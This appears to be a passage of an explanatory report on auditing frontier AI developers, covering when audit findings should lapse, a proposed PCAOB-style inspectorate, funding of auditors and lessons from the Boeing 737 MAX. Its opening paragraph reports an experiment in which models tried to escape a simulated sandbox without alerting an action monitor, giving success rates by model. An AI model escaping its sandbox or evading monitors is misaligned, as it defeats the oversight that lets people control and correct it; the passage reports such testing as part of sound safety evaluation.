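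A safeguard can also become less effective without being changed, because the model it guards has become more capable. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, earlier models escaped without setting off an alarm in less than 15% of the attempts they carried out, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 45%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, an auditor who had approved the monitor for an earlier model should not assume that it works as well on Mythos 5.2.

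It is hard to decide which changes should cancel an audit's findings, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no consensus exists. If every new instruction to a chatbot canceled the findings, they would never be valid long enough to be useful, and customers would soon ignore the warnings. If the developer decided, its product team could call a new model a "minor update", as Tarnbrook's did. The auditor and developer could instead agree on a list of triggers before the audit, and the release system could automatically notify the auditor when one occurred. The list would be imperfect, but the auditor would learn about the changes on it before the next yearly audit.

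### A public body that inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors. The nonprofit could fine auditors or take away their accreditation, and a government would approve its standards. It could pay more than a government agency, which matters when AI companies are competing for the same experts. It would check some audits by giving a second auditor the same access and having them repeat the work, much as the researchers in Gujarat had other people repeat pollution measurements.

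Having an overseer repeat part of every audit would be much more practical for frontier AI than for SOC 2, because there are so few developers. A SOC 2 overseer could examine only a tiny share of the reports that accountants sign. If ten frontier developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, repeating a fifth of the work in each would cost about $2 million a year.

The PCAOB's record is a reason for caution. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail, decades after the Enron scandal led to the board's creation. Inspectors can make auditors document their work without making them think harder about it. An AI inspectorate would need people who can tell a good capability test from a bad one, and many of those people work for developers or own shares in them.

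Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a public body relies too heavily on the company it oversees. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, under authority delegated by the US aviation regulator. In an internal survey, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator perceived "undue pressure" from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI inspectorate that could not run its own tests would depend on developers in the same way.

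The Business Software Alliance objects to giving weak auditors official recognition. That objection also supports inspections, because an official body would use them to find such auditors. The group would prefer established accreditation systems. These systems could start sooner, but they would need new technical expertise, and the certifiers they accredit would still normally depend on fees from the companies they audit.

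Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the developer. An inspectorate could collect the fees and assign the auditors, but under the Illinois law the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. A national inspectorate with these powers would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI said in September that it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, according to CIO Dive.
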